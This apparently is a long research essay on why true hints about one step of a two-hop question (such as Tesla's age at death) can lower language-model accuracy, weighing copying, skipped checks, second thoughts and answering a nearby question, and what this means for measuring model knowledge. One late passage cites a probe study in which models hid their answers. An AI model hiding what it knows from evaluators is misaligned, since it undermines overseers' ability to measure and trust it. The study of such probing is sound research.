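The table shows what each version predicts. **All the percentages are invented**, and only their pattern matters. Except in the last two rows, the figures are accuracies when the hinted component is Tesla's age.

| Prompt | Distrust | Neglect | Removal |
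|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Neutral sentence added | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Hint without a source | 85% | 95% | 85% |
| Hint from an encyclopedia | 92% | 95% | 85% |
| Hint from an anonymous comment | 75% | 95% | 85% |
| Hint restated before answering | 85% | 98% | 85% |
| "86" written into the question | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Typical new mistake when the hint gives Tesla's age | 179 | None | 92 |
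| Typical new mistake when the hint gives uranium's number | 324 | None | 86 |

Under both distrust and removal, the error should involve whichever fact the prompt supplies. If the model gets Tesla's age wrong no matter which fact is supplied, the age is probably the harder fact. Changing the hint's stated source then helps distinguish distrust from removal, since a more reputable source should reduce distrust but not affect removal. The wrong answers also help distinguish them. Hinting each fact in turn helps to rule out copying, a rival explanation, because a model that copies will answer with the hinted number, while a model that removes the hinted part will answer with the other number.

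The prediction for restating the hint is the least certain. If the model was neglecting the hint, writing it out should make the model use it, but Shi's trained models show that a model able to state a fact may still not use it. Restating may also help for reasons unrelated to the hint. Li and Goyal inserted irrelevant reasoning into models' chains of thought on problems the models had solved, and found that the models recovered more often if they had first restated the question. When they had, 13 of the 15 models recovered more than 83.5% of the time on average. The researcher should therefore include a condition in which the model restates the question or the neutral sentence, and compare it with restating the hint.

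A model can use a hint without mentioning it, so checking for the hint in the model's written reasoning would be a simpler but unreliable way to tell whether the model ignored it. Marioriyad and colleagues found that models often acknowledged a bare correct hint less than 10% of the time, even though the hints raised their accuracy. Macar and colleagues also found that hints can influence a chain of thought that never mentions them.

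With an open model, a researcher can test for neglect more directly by blocking the later text from drawing on the hint inside the network. Shi used a similar method to find the layers at which the second lookup stops using the bridge entity. If the model neglects the hint, blocking it should change nothing. If blocking it restores the accuracy lost when the hint was added, the model must have been using the hint.

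The hint's position also needs to vary, because Ni found that a bare false claim did the most harm when it was placed just before the model's answer. A true hint might have a different effect there than it does before the question.

The test could also count against all three versions at once. If stating Tesla's age lowered accuracy but the typical new mistake was 324, the model would be using 86 correctly and getting uranium wrong. The hint would then be harming the part that the prompt didn't supply.

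## Other explanations: copying, skipped checks and second thoughts

Discounting means the model uses the hint too little. It could also rely on the hint too much, by giving the stated 86 as its final answer or by answering a different question that the hint settles. Or it could use the 86 correctly and still get the final answer wrong, because it skips a check it would normally make or abandons the right answer after reaching it. Nobody seems to have tested any of these four explanations on a hinted component. The evidence comes from models that recalled the bridge entity themselves, received another kind of hint, or received no hint.

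### Copying the bridge entity

The copying explanation is that stating the bridge entity makes the model more likely to give it as the final answer. For example, the question asks for an element, but the model replies "86" without doing the second lookup.

Models make this mistake even without a hint. In *Back Attention*, Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025) studied how Llama 2 7B completes prompts such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is". The right answer is Leopold, and the bridge entity is Maria, Mozart's mother. In 568 cases where all the entities were people, they compared how highly the model ranked three names. The right answer ranked highest in 52.3% of cases, the bridge entity in 42.4%, and the name reached by skipping the first relation (here Constanze, Mozart's own wife) in 5.3%.

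To explain these failures, Yu and colleagues first traced how the model recalls a single fact, such as the name of Mozart's mother, and found that it does so in four stages.

1. At the word "Mozart", the lower layers activate what the model has stored about him.
2. Also at "Mozart", attention (the mechanism that carries information between parts of a text) draws out his attributes. These include both "Maria" and "Leopold", because the model has not yet read which relative the prompt asks about.
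3. At "mother" and at the last word of the prompt, deeper layers combine these attributes with the relation.
4. At the same two places, the model extracts "Maria" as the answer.

The problem with the two-hop prompt starts at the word "mother". The model reads from left to right, so its hidden state at "mother" is the same whether the prompt stops there or continues to the mother's spouse. Either way, the upper layers at that word favor "Maria". In the failed cases, the end of the prompt receives this information at about layer 28. The last layer is 31, so only a few layers are left to get from Maria to her husband. Those layers make "Leopold" more probable, but the same information makes "Maria" even more probable.

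*Hopping Too Late* had already suggested that a model may resolve the first fact too late to look up the second. The researchers took hidden states from two-hop prompts, had the model describe in words what each one represented, and noted the first layer where the right entity appeared. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the bridge entity appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the model answered correctly and at layer 11.9 when it failed. It appeared later in the failures for four of the six models tested, and slightly earlier for the other two.

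They then copied hidden states from later layers back into earlier ones, which gave the model more layers to finish in. This could correct up to 66% of the failures. That is an upper limit, because a failure counted as correctable if any choice of layers worked. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes the same order. In the model it examined, evidence of the bridge entity was strong by layer 5, and the final answer began to emerge only after that.

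If the model fails because the first lookup finishes too late, a hint should help, because the second lookup no longer has to wait for the first. But the hint also gives the model another place to copy 86 from. These studies don't show which effect is larger, because their models had to recall the bridge entity without a hint.

Copying is probably more common when the bridge entity could pass for an answer. Maria and Leopold are both people, but 86 is not the name of an element. A mismatch in type doesn't rule out copying. After Shi trained models on new facts, 25–56% of their errors on two-hop questions were the bridge entity, such as "Japan" for a question about a head of state. However, the training had taught those models to output "Japan", which a hint in the prompt doesn't do.

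Copying is easy to recognize when the question asks for a sum, such as Tesla's age at death plus the atomic number of uranium. A model that copies the hint will answer 86 if the hint gives Tesla's age and 92 if it gives uranium's atomic number. A model that discounts the hint will instead leave out the hinted number or change it.

This explanation is hard to reconcile with the fact that models usually do better when the prompt names the bridge entity. In one of Shi's tests, replacing the description of the bridge entity with its name raised accuracy on the second fact from 3–6% to 22–34%. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 a table of all the possible values for each fact in a chain. When he repeated the problem and the tables, the model answered the two- and three-fact questions perfectly without written reasoning. It could evidently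 read a bridge entity from the prompt and go on to the next fact. Llama 2 7B is a small model from 2023, and its mistakes may be a poor guide to those of current models.

### Skipped checks

A model may get some of its right answers by checking its work. If a hint leads it to skip the check, it will miss mistakes it would otherwise have caught, even though the hint is true and the model uses it correctly. Suppose that a model's first attempt is right 90% of the time and that checking corrects half of its mistakes, which raises accuracy to 95%. A hint that only made the model skip the check would lower accuracy to 90%.

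The clearest example comes from Roig's database task, where Qwen3 235B stopped sampling the data once it had the hints. Without them, it had tried to sample 15 times and succeeded 14 times. If the hints had made no difference, all 15 attempts would fall in the same condition, with or without hints, less than once in 10,000 times by chance, so the hints do seem to have suppressed sampling.

The skipped checks still explain only a small part of the drop in accuracy. The model succeeded 59 fewer times with the hints. Even if each of the 14 successful checks had prevented a failure, they would account for less than a quarter of that difference.

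The capitalization errors, which seem to have caused most of the drop in accuracy, fit a broader version of the idea. Copying "active" exactly as written isn't a check, but the habit produced right answers, and the hints displaced it.

Experiments that cut a chain of thought short suggest how much accuracy a model can lose by doing less work. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, replayed several stopping rules on competition mathematics problems from MATH-500. One rule, based on agreement between the model's successive answers, used 42% fewer tokens but lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 77.3% to 65.5%. A 7-billion-parameter model fell from 77.5% to 61.3%. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also reports that stopping too early was the main failure for most such methods on the two models it examined.

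A hint that made a model finish early might also lower its accuracy. But many of the losses under the rule occurred because it interrupted the model before it had found an answer, whereas a model that stops because it was given a correct result already has one.

For the Tesla question, a model using a chain of thought might normally write out his dates, subtract them, name the element, and count along the periodic table to confirm it. With the hint, it might skip to naming the element and write "astatine", which is element 85, without checking it. The mistake would then be in the component that the hint didn't supply, whereas discounting would cause a mistake in the component that it did. On the sum, a total of 324 would suggest a skipped check, because it comes from using uranium's mass number.

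If the hint makes the model skip checks, its chain of thought should also be shorter with the hint, and telling it to check every step should restore its accuracy. A model that has to answer directly has no written check to skip. It might make an internal check instead, but there's no evidence of this for two-hop questions.

Skipped checks also seem unlikely to explain much of the lower accuracy on tasks the model already solves, because a check can only correct an answer that would have been wrong, and few are on these tasks. Supplying a result usually helps more than it hurts, at least on hard problems. In *Classroom Final Exam* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning problems tested by instructors, giving a model a single intermediate step with its answer could help nearly as much as giving it much longer reasoning without answers.

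### Second thoughts

A reasoning model can write the right answer in its chain of thought, keep reasoning, and finish with a wrong one. "Second thoughts" here means only that sequence. Models also do this without hints, so it explains the drop in accuracy only if a correct hint makes it happen more often.

In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2026) traced much of this extra reasoning to internal bias, their term for the answer a model gives when it has to reply immediately. They collected 64 such replies to each question and compared them with the answer the model reached by reasoning. For example, a model's immediate answer to how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry" may be two. When it reasons, it spells the word out, counts three, and writes "Wait".

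Across three models and three sets of questions, the models wrote 21–43% more on the half of the questions where the quick guesses were further from the reasoned answer. They took nearly the same time to reach a first answer on both halves, so harder questions don't seem to explain the difference.

When a model was about to reconsider, its attention to the question rose to more than four times the usual level. Dang and colleagues suspected that this extra attention brought back the quick guess. To test this, they deleted the question from the prompt after a 14-billion-parameter model had written its first answer, then let the model continue.

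| Questions | Accuracy with the question kept | Accuracy with the question deleted | Reduction in reasoning after the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters, in English | 93.8% | 93.2% | 31% |
| Counting letters, in Chinese | 73.4% | 72.9% | 36% |
| KnowLogic (logic puzzles) | 27.2% | 29.3% | 33% |
| AIME 2024 | 63.3% | 66.7% | 54% |
| AIME 2025 | 36.7% | 46.7% | 34% |

The model wrote much less, but its accuracy changed very little on the easier questions. The gains amount to one problem on AIME 2024 and three on AIME 2025. Dang and colleagues attribute the improvements on the harder sets largely to the model finishing problems on which it had previously repeated itself endlessly. So internal bias wasted a lot of tokens in this experiment but doesn't seem to have prevented many correct answers.

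Another of their experiments suggests that correct information should reduce second thoughts. They trained the same model on statements giving the right answers to questions where its quick guesses had been poor. Its accuracy on those questions was 76.6%, compared with 67.0% after training on correct statements about other questions, and its reasoning was about a third shorter. Training on false statements had the opposite effect. A hint in the prompt may not work like training, but "Tesla died at 86" would probably bring the quick guess closer to radon and leave the model with less to reconsider.

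Models sometimes return to a first guess after working out a better answer. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested them on interactive puzzles like those websites use to keep out bots. In one puzzle, a model computed where a falling block would land and stated this as its conclusion. It then submitted the cell it had picked at the start because it was unsure how far the block would fall.

True information can also set off a reversal. Roig describes a task in which Qwen3 235B had to find words at certain positions in a file. The model would write working code and receive the message "Code executed successfully with no output". The message was correct, but the model sometimes wrongly concluded from it that the tool was broken and tried to count the words itself, which always failed. Roig didn't test the model without the message, so we can't say how much harm it did.

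#### How often models lose a right answer

A 2026 experiment on "fragile correctness" measured how often Gemma 4 12B, an open model from Google, reached a right answer and then abandoned it. The researchers interrupted the model's reasoning at several points on 1,198 multiple-choice questions and recorded the answer it favored each time. On 14.9% of the questions, the model favored the right answer at some point but finished with a wrong one. A stricter count gave 4.3%.

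Many of these may not have been real losses. According to the write-up, a model that is guessing will sometimes pick the right option and then switch to another. Such guessing probably explains part of why the loss rate was higher on GPQA Diamond (28.8%) than on MMLU-Pro (12.2%), because GPQA Diamond is very hard and has only four options per question, while MMLU-Pro has up to ten.

When the researchers reran the questions on which the model had lost the right answer, it lost the answer again on 46.8% of them. In about a quarter of the reruns, the model had given the right answer a probability above 90% before losing it, which makes guessing a less likely explanation. But each rerun started the question from the beginning, so the repeated losses could just mean that those questions were hard for the model.

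Zhou and colleagues avoided part of this problem by restarting from the point where the model had the right answer. They took 379 such points from the 1.5-billion-parameter model's reasoning, regardless of how the chain ended, and sampled four continuations from each. Accuracy fell by an average of 3.6 percentage points. At 348 of the points, all four continuations kept the right answer. The losses were concentrated in a few problems. Continuations from the 12 points whose original chains had ended wrong kept the right answer only 47.9% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the rest. Some of the right answers may still have been lucky guesses, but those are less common on mathematics problems that aren't multiple choice.

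In the same study, accuracy among unfinished chains falls as they get longer because easy problems tend to finish early and correctly, leaving mostly hard ones. This drop is commonly mistaken for evidence that models abandon right answers on second thought. Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, accuracy among the small model's unfinished chains fell by 8.3 points. The chains that kept going improved by 8.5 points, but losing the finished chains lowered the average by 16.8.

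Looking only at failed chains also makes second thoughts seem more harmful than they are. *ARBOR* (2026) reports that between a sixth and a third of failed chains contained a correct solution. But most chains in which a model finished a correct solution and then tried again still ended with the right answer. Some apparent reversals may not be changes of answer. In *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, the model's written answer stayed the same in about 40% of the examined switches between correct and incorrect.

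#### When the answer comes from outside

Cuesta-Ramirez, Beaussant and Mounsif (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight*, came closest to testing second thoughts about a supplied answer. They inserted complete correct solutions to AIME 2024 problems into models' chains of thought, worded as if the model had written them. The models often kept reasoning at length, and sometimes rejected the solution and gave a wrong answer. On one very hard problem, a model wrote nearly 3,000 more tokens before accepting the right answer, seemingly only because it was short of time.

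The study measured the extra text but doesn't report how many right answers the insertions made wrong. It does show that a correct answer in the chain of thought isn't always enough to end the reasoning. A component hint leaves more work to do, so there are more opportunities for this to happen.

Second thoughts can't lower accuracy when the model must answer directly, but discounting can. If second thoughts are the cause when the model uses a chain of thought, "radon" should appear in the reasoning before the wrong answer, and stopping the model at its first complete answer should prevent the loss of accuracy.

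But the possible harm seems small. Zhou and colleagues calculated what would happen if someone who knew the right answers stopped every chain at its best point. Accuracy would rise by only 1.8 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.5 for the larger one. They also found that further reasoning can protect a model from a misleading hint. They inserted such hints into its reasoning at 90 places where it had the right answer. When the model answered immediately, it was correct 32.2% of the time. When it kept reasoning, its final answer was correct 93.6% of the time, almost the same as without the hint.

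### Answering a nearby question

A true statement can also lead a model to answer a different question from the one asked. *TruthTrap* (Shafiei, Saffari and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions about Iran, in Farsi and English. In one question, the models had to choose which country the first wife of the writer Mohammad Ali Jamalzadeh came from. She was Swiss. The hint was that he married a German student in 1931, which is true, but that was his second marriage. With this hint, most of the models chose Germany.

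Nine models answered each question directly, returning only the number of an option. The table gives their average results.

| Added to the question | Accuracy, English | Chose the misleading option, English | Accuracy, Farsi | Chose the misleading option, Farsi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.3% | 22.7% | 48.4% | 22.1% |
| True but misleading hint | 22.8% | 67.1% | 24.7% | 65.7% |
| Explanation that supports the right answer | 96.8% | 2.0% | 96.8% | 2.4% |

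Accuracy fell by about 25 points on average, so the hints led the models to get wrong at least half of the questions they had answered correctly without them. In English, GPT-4o's accuracy fell the least, from 57.4% to 44.0%, while DeepSeek-V3's fell from 53.0% to 17.0%. The experiment had no neutral sentence as a control, but extra text alone wouldn't push the models so strongly towards one wrong option.

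The test was designed to produce these large drops. The annotators rewrote or replaced hints that were not misleading enough. The prompt introduced each hint with "Here is a piece of information", which suggests that it is useful, and put it just before the model's answer, where Ni found that false claims did the most harm. The models also knew fewer than half of the answers to begin with. Someone who didn't know where Jamalzadeh's first wife came from could sensibly choose Germany after reading that sentence.

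The hints also don't fit the definition of a hint used so far, because they are true but irrelevant to the answer. TruthTrap therefore shows that true statements can greatly lower accuracy, but not that relevant ones do.

Copying could explain part of the result, since many of the hints point to a wrong option. But if the models had always chosen the option the added sentence supported, they would have followed hints and explanations equally often. They followed the explanations about 97% of the time and the hints about 66%, so either the relevance of the added sentence or the models' own knowledge must have made some difference.

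Distrust of the hints doesn't explain the results well. Shafiei and colleagues separately asked the models whether each hint was true. The models changed their answers about 38% of the time after hints they had called true, about 45% after hints they had called false, and about 50% after hints they were uncertain about. If distrust were the cause, they should have changed their answers least after hints they had called false. The most likely reason they changed more often after false or uncertain hints is that they had learned less about those subjects, so their original answers were guesses and changed more easily.

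A hint about a component can act in the same way because a two-hop question contains a simpler question. "Tesla died at 86" answers the question of how old Tesla was when he died, and most of that question's words appear in the longer one. Shafiei and colleagues found that models struggled most when a hint shared a person, institution or date with the correct explanation but differed in the detail that mattered. The Tesla hint overlaps with the correct explanation even more, because it is the first half of that explanation.

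For the Tesla question, copying the hint and answering the nearby question would both produce 86. A researcher could separate the two by giving the model Tesla's dates of birth and death instead of his age. A model that copies might then answer 1943, while one that answers the nearby question would still answer 86. Repeating the full question after the hint should make the model less likely to answer the nearby question. Attributing the hint to a more reputable source probably wouldn't, although it should help if the model distrusts the hint.

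One clear weakness of the comparison with TruthTrap is that Tesla's age is a step towards the answer, while Jamalzadeh's second marriage leads away from it. The Tesla question also asks for an element, which should rule out a number, whereas every option in TruthTrap was the right kind of answer. If component hints cause this mistake, it should be most common on questions like the one about Mozart's mother, where the nearby answer is also a person.

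### What each explanation predicts

In the table, the hint is "Tesla died at 86". The sum is his age at death plus the atomic number of uranium, and the right total is 178.

| Explanation | Direct answering | Chain of thought | Likely mistake on the element question | Likely mistake on the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Fits well | Less likely, because the model can write out the second step | "86" | 86 |
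| Skipped checks | Hardly applies | Needs written reasoning or the use of tools | A slip in the second lookup, such as astatine | 324, from using 238 for uranium |
| Second thoughts | Cannot apply | Needed | A wrong element, after the model has written "radon" | A wrong total, after the model has written 178 |
| Answering a nearby question | Fits well | Possible, but untested in TruthTrap | "86", even if the hint gives only his dates | 86, even if the hint gives only his dates |
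| Discounting, for comparison | Possible | Possible | Francium, or an unrelated element | 179 or 92 |

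## What the effect does to measurements of knowledge

Researchers can use hints to find out which part of a task a model can't do. They supply one part, measure how much accuracy rises, and interpret the rise as the share of questions the model failed because it didn't know that part. If correct hints can lower accuracy, this inference is unreliable and sometimes produces impossible numbers.

### Where the division goes wrong

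Suppose a model knows the first fact in a share k of a set of two-hop questions and, once it has that fact, answers correctly in a share r of cases. It should then answer kr of the questions correctly without a hint, and r of them when the prompt supplies the first fact. Dividing the score without the hint by the score with it gives k. Subtracting the score without the hint from the score with it gives r − kr, the share of questions that the model failed only because it lacked the first fact.

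A model that scores 60% unaided and 75% with the hint therefore seems to know the first fact 80% of the time. Without the hint, it fails 40 of every 100 questions, and 15 of those failures seem to be due to the missing fact. Both figures are plausible.

Suppose the model scores 80% unaided and 72% with the hint. The division gives 0.80/0.72 = 1.11, or a 111% chance that the model knew the first fact. The subtraction gives −8% as the share of questions the model failed because it lacked that fact.

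The inference rests on three premises.

1. The model can't answer correctly unless it knows the first fact.
2. Knowing the first fact is unrelated to being able to do the rest.
3. Reading the first fact in the prompt leaves the model as well placed to do the rest as recalling it would.

All three assumptions are doubtful, but only a failure of the last can explain the 111%. If the model gets some answers right by a guess or a shortcut, it can do the same with the hint, so the hint shouldn't lower its score. If it tends to know either both facts or neither, the division gives the wrong value for k, but never a value above 1, because the questions on which it knows both facts are a subset of those on which it can do the rest.

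Unless the drop is due to chance, the hint must have changed how the model did the rest, whether through copying, discounting or something else. The harm rate must be at least 10%, because at least 8 of every 80 correct answers became wrong with the hint. On a small test, the drop could well be due to chance. With 50 questions, the two scores would be 40 and 36 correct answers.

A researcher can tell that an impossible number is wrong, but she may not notice the error when the hint does harm and accuracy still rises. Suppose the model knows 80% of the first facts and normally gets the rest of the question right 90% of the time, so it scores 72% unaided. If the hint lowers the 90% to 80%, the hinted score is 80%, and dividing the unaided score by the hinted score gives 0.72/0.80 = 0.90. The researcher concludes that the model knows 90% of the first facts, and she can't tell from the two scores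 that the true figure is 80%.

A supplied fact can also make the rest of the question easier, and then the division understates what the model knows. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* includes a question about an element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. An airport is named after the inventor, and the question identifies that airport through a chain that starts with Albert Einstein's birthplace. Other versions of the question replace part of the chain with its result. The model had to answer directly.

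| Where the chain starts | Accuracy | Attempts | Chance that the model knew the next step, by division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 20 | 32% |
| Ulm | 62% | 50 | 89% |
| The Danube | 70% | 50 | 70% |
| Belgrade | 100% | 20 | – |

One of the strongest models of 2026 probably knew that Einstein was born in Ulm but had trouble fitting one more step into a direct answer. By the reasoning above, it had only a 32% chance of knowing this. The exact percentages mean little, because they come from a few attempts at a single question, and the new versions replaced words instead of adding a hint.

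Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* allows a firmer check because it also tested the single facts. Claude Opus 4.5 got fewer than 31% of the two-hop questions right unaided. With repeated tables of possible facts in the prompt, it got all of them right, along with more than 75% of the four-hop questions. Dividing the unaided two-hop score by the score with the tables would suggest that the model knew both facts less than 31% of the time, but its score on the single facts implies about 99%. As Greenblatt points out, the tables turn the task into matching strings of text, which requires no knowledge.

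Text that contains no facts can produce the same illusion. The numbers 1 to 300 raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 46% to 60%. If those numbers had been a hint, dividing 46% by 60% would have implied that the model knew the hinted fact 77% of the time.

### Having every fact and still failing

Other studies confirm that a model can know each fact a question depends on and still answer incorrectly. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* trained models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. The models recalled each fact perfectly, but without a chain of thought they did no better than chance on questions that combined two of them.

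Gu, Tong and colleagues (*Omanic*, 2026) used 967 multiple-choice questions with four steps each. One asks which political party was founded a certain number of years before 1968 in a certain country. The model has to work out the country from the author of the play *Candida*, and the number of years from how many different committees of three can be chosen from seven people (35). The researchers also asked about each step separately.

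Even when models had answered all four steps correctly, they got only about 60% of the full questions right under direct prompting. With four options to choose from, some of that was probably luck. A chain of thought added 21.9 points on these questions by helping the models combine facts they knew. It couldn't supply missing facts, so it made almost no difference (−0.7 points) when a model had got three of the steps wrong.

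The step scores also allow a rough test of the division, because the last step included the correct results of the earlier ones. After an adjustment for guessing, the division implies that GPT-5.4 could do the first three steps 59% of the time, while multiplying its scores on those steps gives 53%. The two figures are 70% and 62% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 48% and 58% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The comparison is loose, because multiplying assumes that success on one step is unrelated to success on another. Still, the division gives the higher figure for two models and the lower figure for the third, so no fixed correction would make it accurate.

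An experiment in *Omanic* comes close to showing the effect. Gu and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B the full question and the correct answers to all earlier steps, then measured how evenly it spread its probability over the options for the next step. A more even spread means more uncertainty. Under direct prompting, the model's uncertainty rose as the correct answers accumulated, and was sometimes slightly higher than when it was given the step alone. The correct answers may not be the cause, because the later steps are harder and the full question added text of its own. The experiment also measured uncertainty rather than accuracy, so it shows only that correct information doesn't always make a model more certain.

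### Four meanings of "the model knows it"

Suppose a model nearly always answers "radon" when given the Tesla question on its own, but often gets it wrong when the prompt also includes "Tesla died at 86". Whether the model knows the answer depends on how we define "knows".

| Meaning of "knows" | Does the model know the answer? | What the harmful hint implies |
|---|---|---|
| Right under one prompt | Yes with the bare question, no with the hint | The claim means little until someone names the prompt |
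| Right under the best prompt found | Yes | The hint makes a poor prompt, but the model knows as much as before |
| Right under varied wording | No, if the hinted question counts as a rewording | The model's knowledge is fragile |
| Recoverable from its activations | Yes, if "radon" can be read from them | Depends on whether "radon" is still readable with the hint |

A harmful hint can't lower a best-prompt score, because the bare question is still on the list of prompts. This gives the researcher the fallback that Good's bettor had, but the model still has to answer whatever prompt it gets.

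It's less clear whether a hinted question counts as a rewording, because it contains more information than the bare question. But that information should make the question easier, so failing it is a worse sign than failing a paraphrase. The model might also know both component facts under any wording and lose only the ability to connect them.

Measurements of a model's knowledge depend heavily on how "knowledge" is defined. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with eight attempts at each question. It counted a fact as "encoded" if the model usually produced it in at least one of two tasks that included the original text leading up to it. It counted a fact as "known" if the model usually answered all four questions about it. Two of the questions ran in the same direction as the text, such as where the band Oasis played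 its first gig, and two ran in reverse, such as which band first played at the Boardwalk club.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without a chain of thought they failed to recall 26–34% of them. Phrasing had no significant effect in any of 104 tests, but the direction of the question mattered. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when the question followed the direction of the text and 74.0% when it was reversed. When reasoning models such as GPT-5 could reason first, they recalled 40–65% of the encoded facts they couldn't recall directly.

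The study also tests supporting evidence as a hint, because the text leading up to a fact is correct and relevant but doesn't contain the answer. The text would count as harmful if a model knew a fact when asked the bare questions but couldn't produce it in either task with the text. Calderon and colleagues found this less than 0.5% of the time and attributed it to noise or grading errors. The test would miss smaller harms, such as a success rate that fell from 100% to 60%, but it gives no sign that background text often stops a model from recalling what it knows.

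### How far a score moves with the prompt

Elicitation means choosing a prompt and setting to get the best performance a model is capable of. Adding contentless filler to the prompt can help, and it raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-hop questions from 18% to 34%, a larger proportional gain than on two-hop questions. Greenblatt also asked which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died plus the number of faces on a cube. Gemini answered correctly 20% of the time without filler and 80% of the time with it. A researcher who counted a question as known when the model usually answered it correctly would reach opposite conclusions from the two prompts.

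Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off, so Greenblatt started the model's reply for it and marked the answer wrong if any reasoning came back. He put the chance that hidden reasoning had greatly inflated the model's scores at a little under 10%.

The same kind of text can also lower a score. In an earlier post, *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt gave models generated arithmetic problems to answer directly. Gemini 3 Pro got 53.2% right with the plain prompt and 68.3% when the prompt stated the problem ten times, but only 31.8% when the numbers 1 to 100 followed the problem. Some of that drop may have come from replies that contained forbidden reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 improved with either addition, from 46.8% to 59.8% with the repeats and 58.7% with the numbers.

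Earlier turns in a conversation also matter. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) studied questions that a model had answered correctly in two wordings before a user talked it into a false answer. They asked each question again after different conversation histories, always telling the model to answer from its own knowledge and disregard any prior claims. Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, had 46 such questions.

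| What came before the final question | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The full conversation, with the false correction | 16 of 46 |
| The original question and the model's correct answer | 32 of 46 |
| The original question and a neutral acknowledgment | 42 of 46 |
| Nothing | 41 of 46 |

False information caused the low score after the full conversation. The model could nearly always produce the fact after a neutral history, so failing a question doesn't prove that it has lost the fact. The corresponding differences for the Qwen and DeepSeek models weren't statistically significant.

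The second row is more relevant to correct hints. The history in that row contained the right answer and nothing false, yet the model did worse than with no history. The difference of nine answers could be chance (p = 0.11 after correction for multiple tests), and the cases came only from questions where the model had already given in to pressure. If the difference is real, the instruction to disregard prior claims may be responsible, because it applied to the model's own correct answer.

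### Reading knowledge from the activations

Researchers look for knowledge in a model's activations, which are the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They train a probe, a simple classifier that uses the activations to predict, for example, whether an answer is correct.

*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) reported a 40% difference between the accuracy of a probe and that of LLaMA 7B's stated answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The comparison was uneven because the probe only had to classify given answers as true or false, which guessing gets right about half the time, while the model had to write its own.

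In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) made the comparison fairer by testing a probe and methods based on the model's output probabilities on the same task. For each of about 1,700 questions, they collected up to 1,000 different answers from the model and measured how often each method ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one. The probe did better than any of the output-based methods, by 40% on average across three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. On 7.2% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model hadn't produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts.

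More recent work suggests that much of this knowledge is less hidden than it seems. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from some premises. It answered "yes" every time, so its accuracy was 50%. A probe scored 0.96 at telling valid conclusions from invalid ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the model's output probabilities scored 0.89 on the same scale, because it tended to give "yes" a lower probability when the conclusion was invalid. Moving the cutoff between "yes" and "no" raised accuracy to 81%, and putting four solved examples in the prompt did about as well. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's advantage over the output probabilities was only 0.008.

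This doesn't refute *Inside-Out*, which already compared its probe with output probabilities and found that the probe did better in every case. Judging a logical conclusion is also a different task from recalling a fact. However, Villuri and colleagues found that when models wrote free answers, ten visible features of the text predicted correctness as well as a probe did. A probe that beats the model's answers may therefore be detecting features that are visible in the text.

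Probes can still detect signs of knowledge in current open models. In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, Dingeto (2026) tested eight models and could pick out which of four answers a model recognised with 70–87% accuracy, compared with 28–40% for questions it couldn't answer. The method also worked when the models hid their answers. In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026), a probe separated known from unknown facts before the model had written anything, but less well in larger models. On the scale used above, it scored 0.95 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.89 for Gemma 4 31B.

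A gap probably exists, at least in small models, but its size depends on the task and on which output measure the probe has to beat. None of these studies probed a model that had been given the correct result of one component. In the Tesla case, a probe would have to look for "radon" rather than 86, because the hint supplied 86 and finding it wouldn't show that the model remembered it. If the model wrote "francium" while its output probabilities still ranked radon high, the hint would have interfered only at the last step. If even a probe found no trace of radon, the hint would probably have disrupted the lookup itself.

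### What an evaluator can report

An evaluator should report the hinted and unhinted scores separately and treat each as a lower bound on what the model can do. A model that scores 80% without hints and 72% with hints can get at least 80% right under some prompt, apart from sampling error. If the questions can't be answered without the first fact, the model also knows at least 80% of the first facts. Neither conclusion depends on how the hint affects the rest of the task.

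It's better to test the first fact by asking for it directly, as in "How old was Tesla when he died?" The question "Which element has atomic number 86?" tests the second fact. If the model answers both correctly but fails the full question, it has trouble combining the facts.

Comparing answers question by question can raise the lower bound on what the model knows. Suppose that out of 1,000 questions the model gets 680 right under both prompts, 120 only without the hint and 40 only with it. Then it gets 840 right under at least one prompt, compared with 800 without the hint. Some of those 840 will be right by chance, since answers vary between runs, so the evaluator should use one set of answers to pick the better prompt for each question and another set to score it.

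The same problem arises when she tries many prompts and reports the best score. Suppose the model has an 80% chance of answering each of 200 questions correctly under any of 20 prompts. The highest of the 20 scores will be about 85% on average. She can remove this bias by using half of the questions to choose the prompt and reporting its score on the other half.

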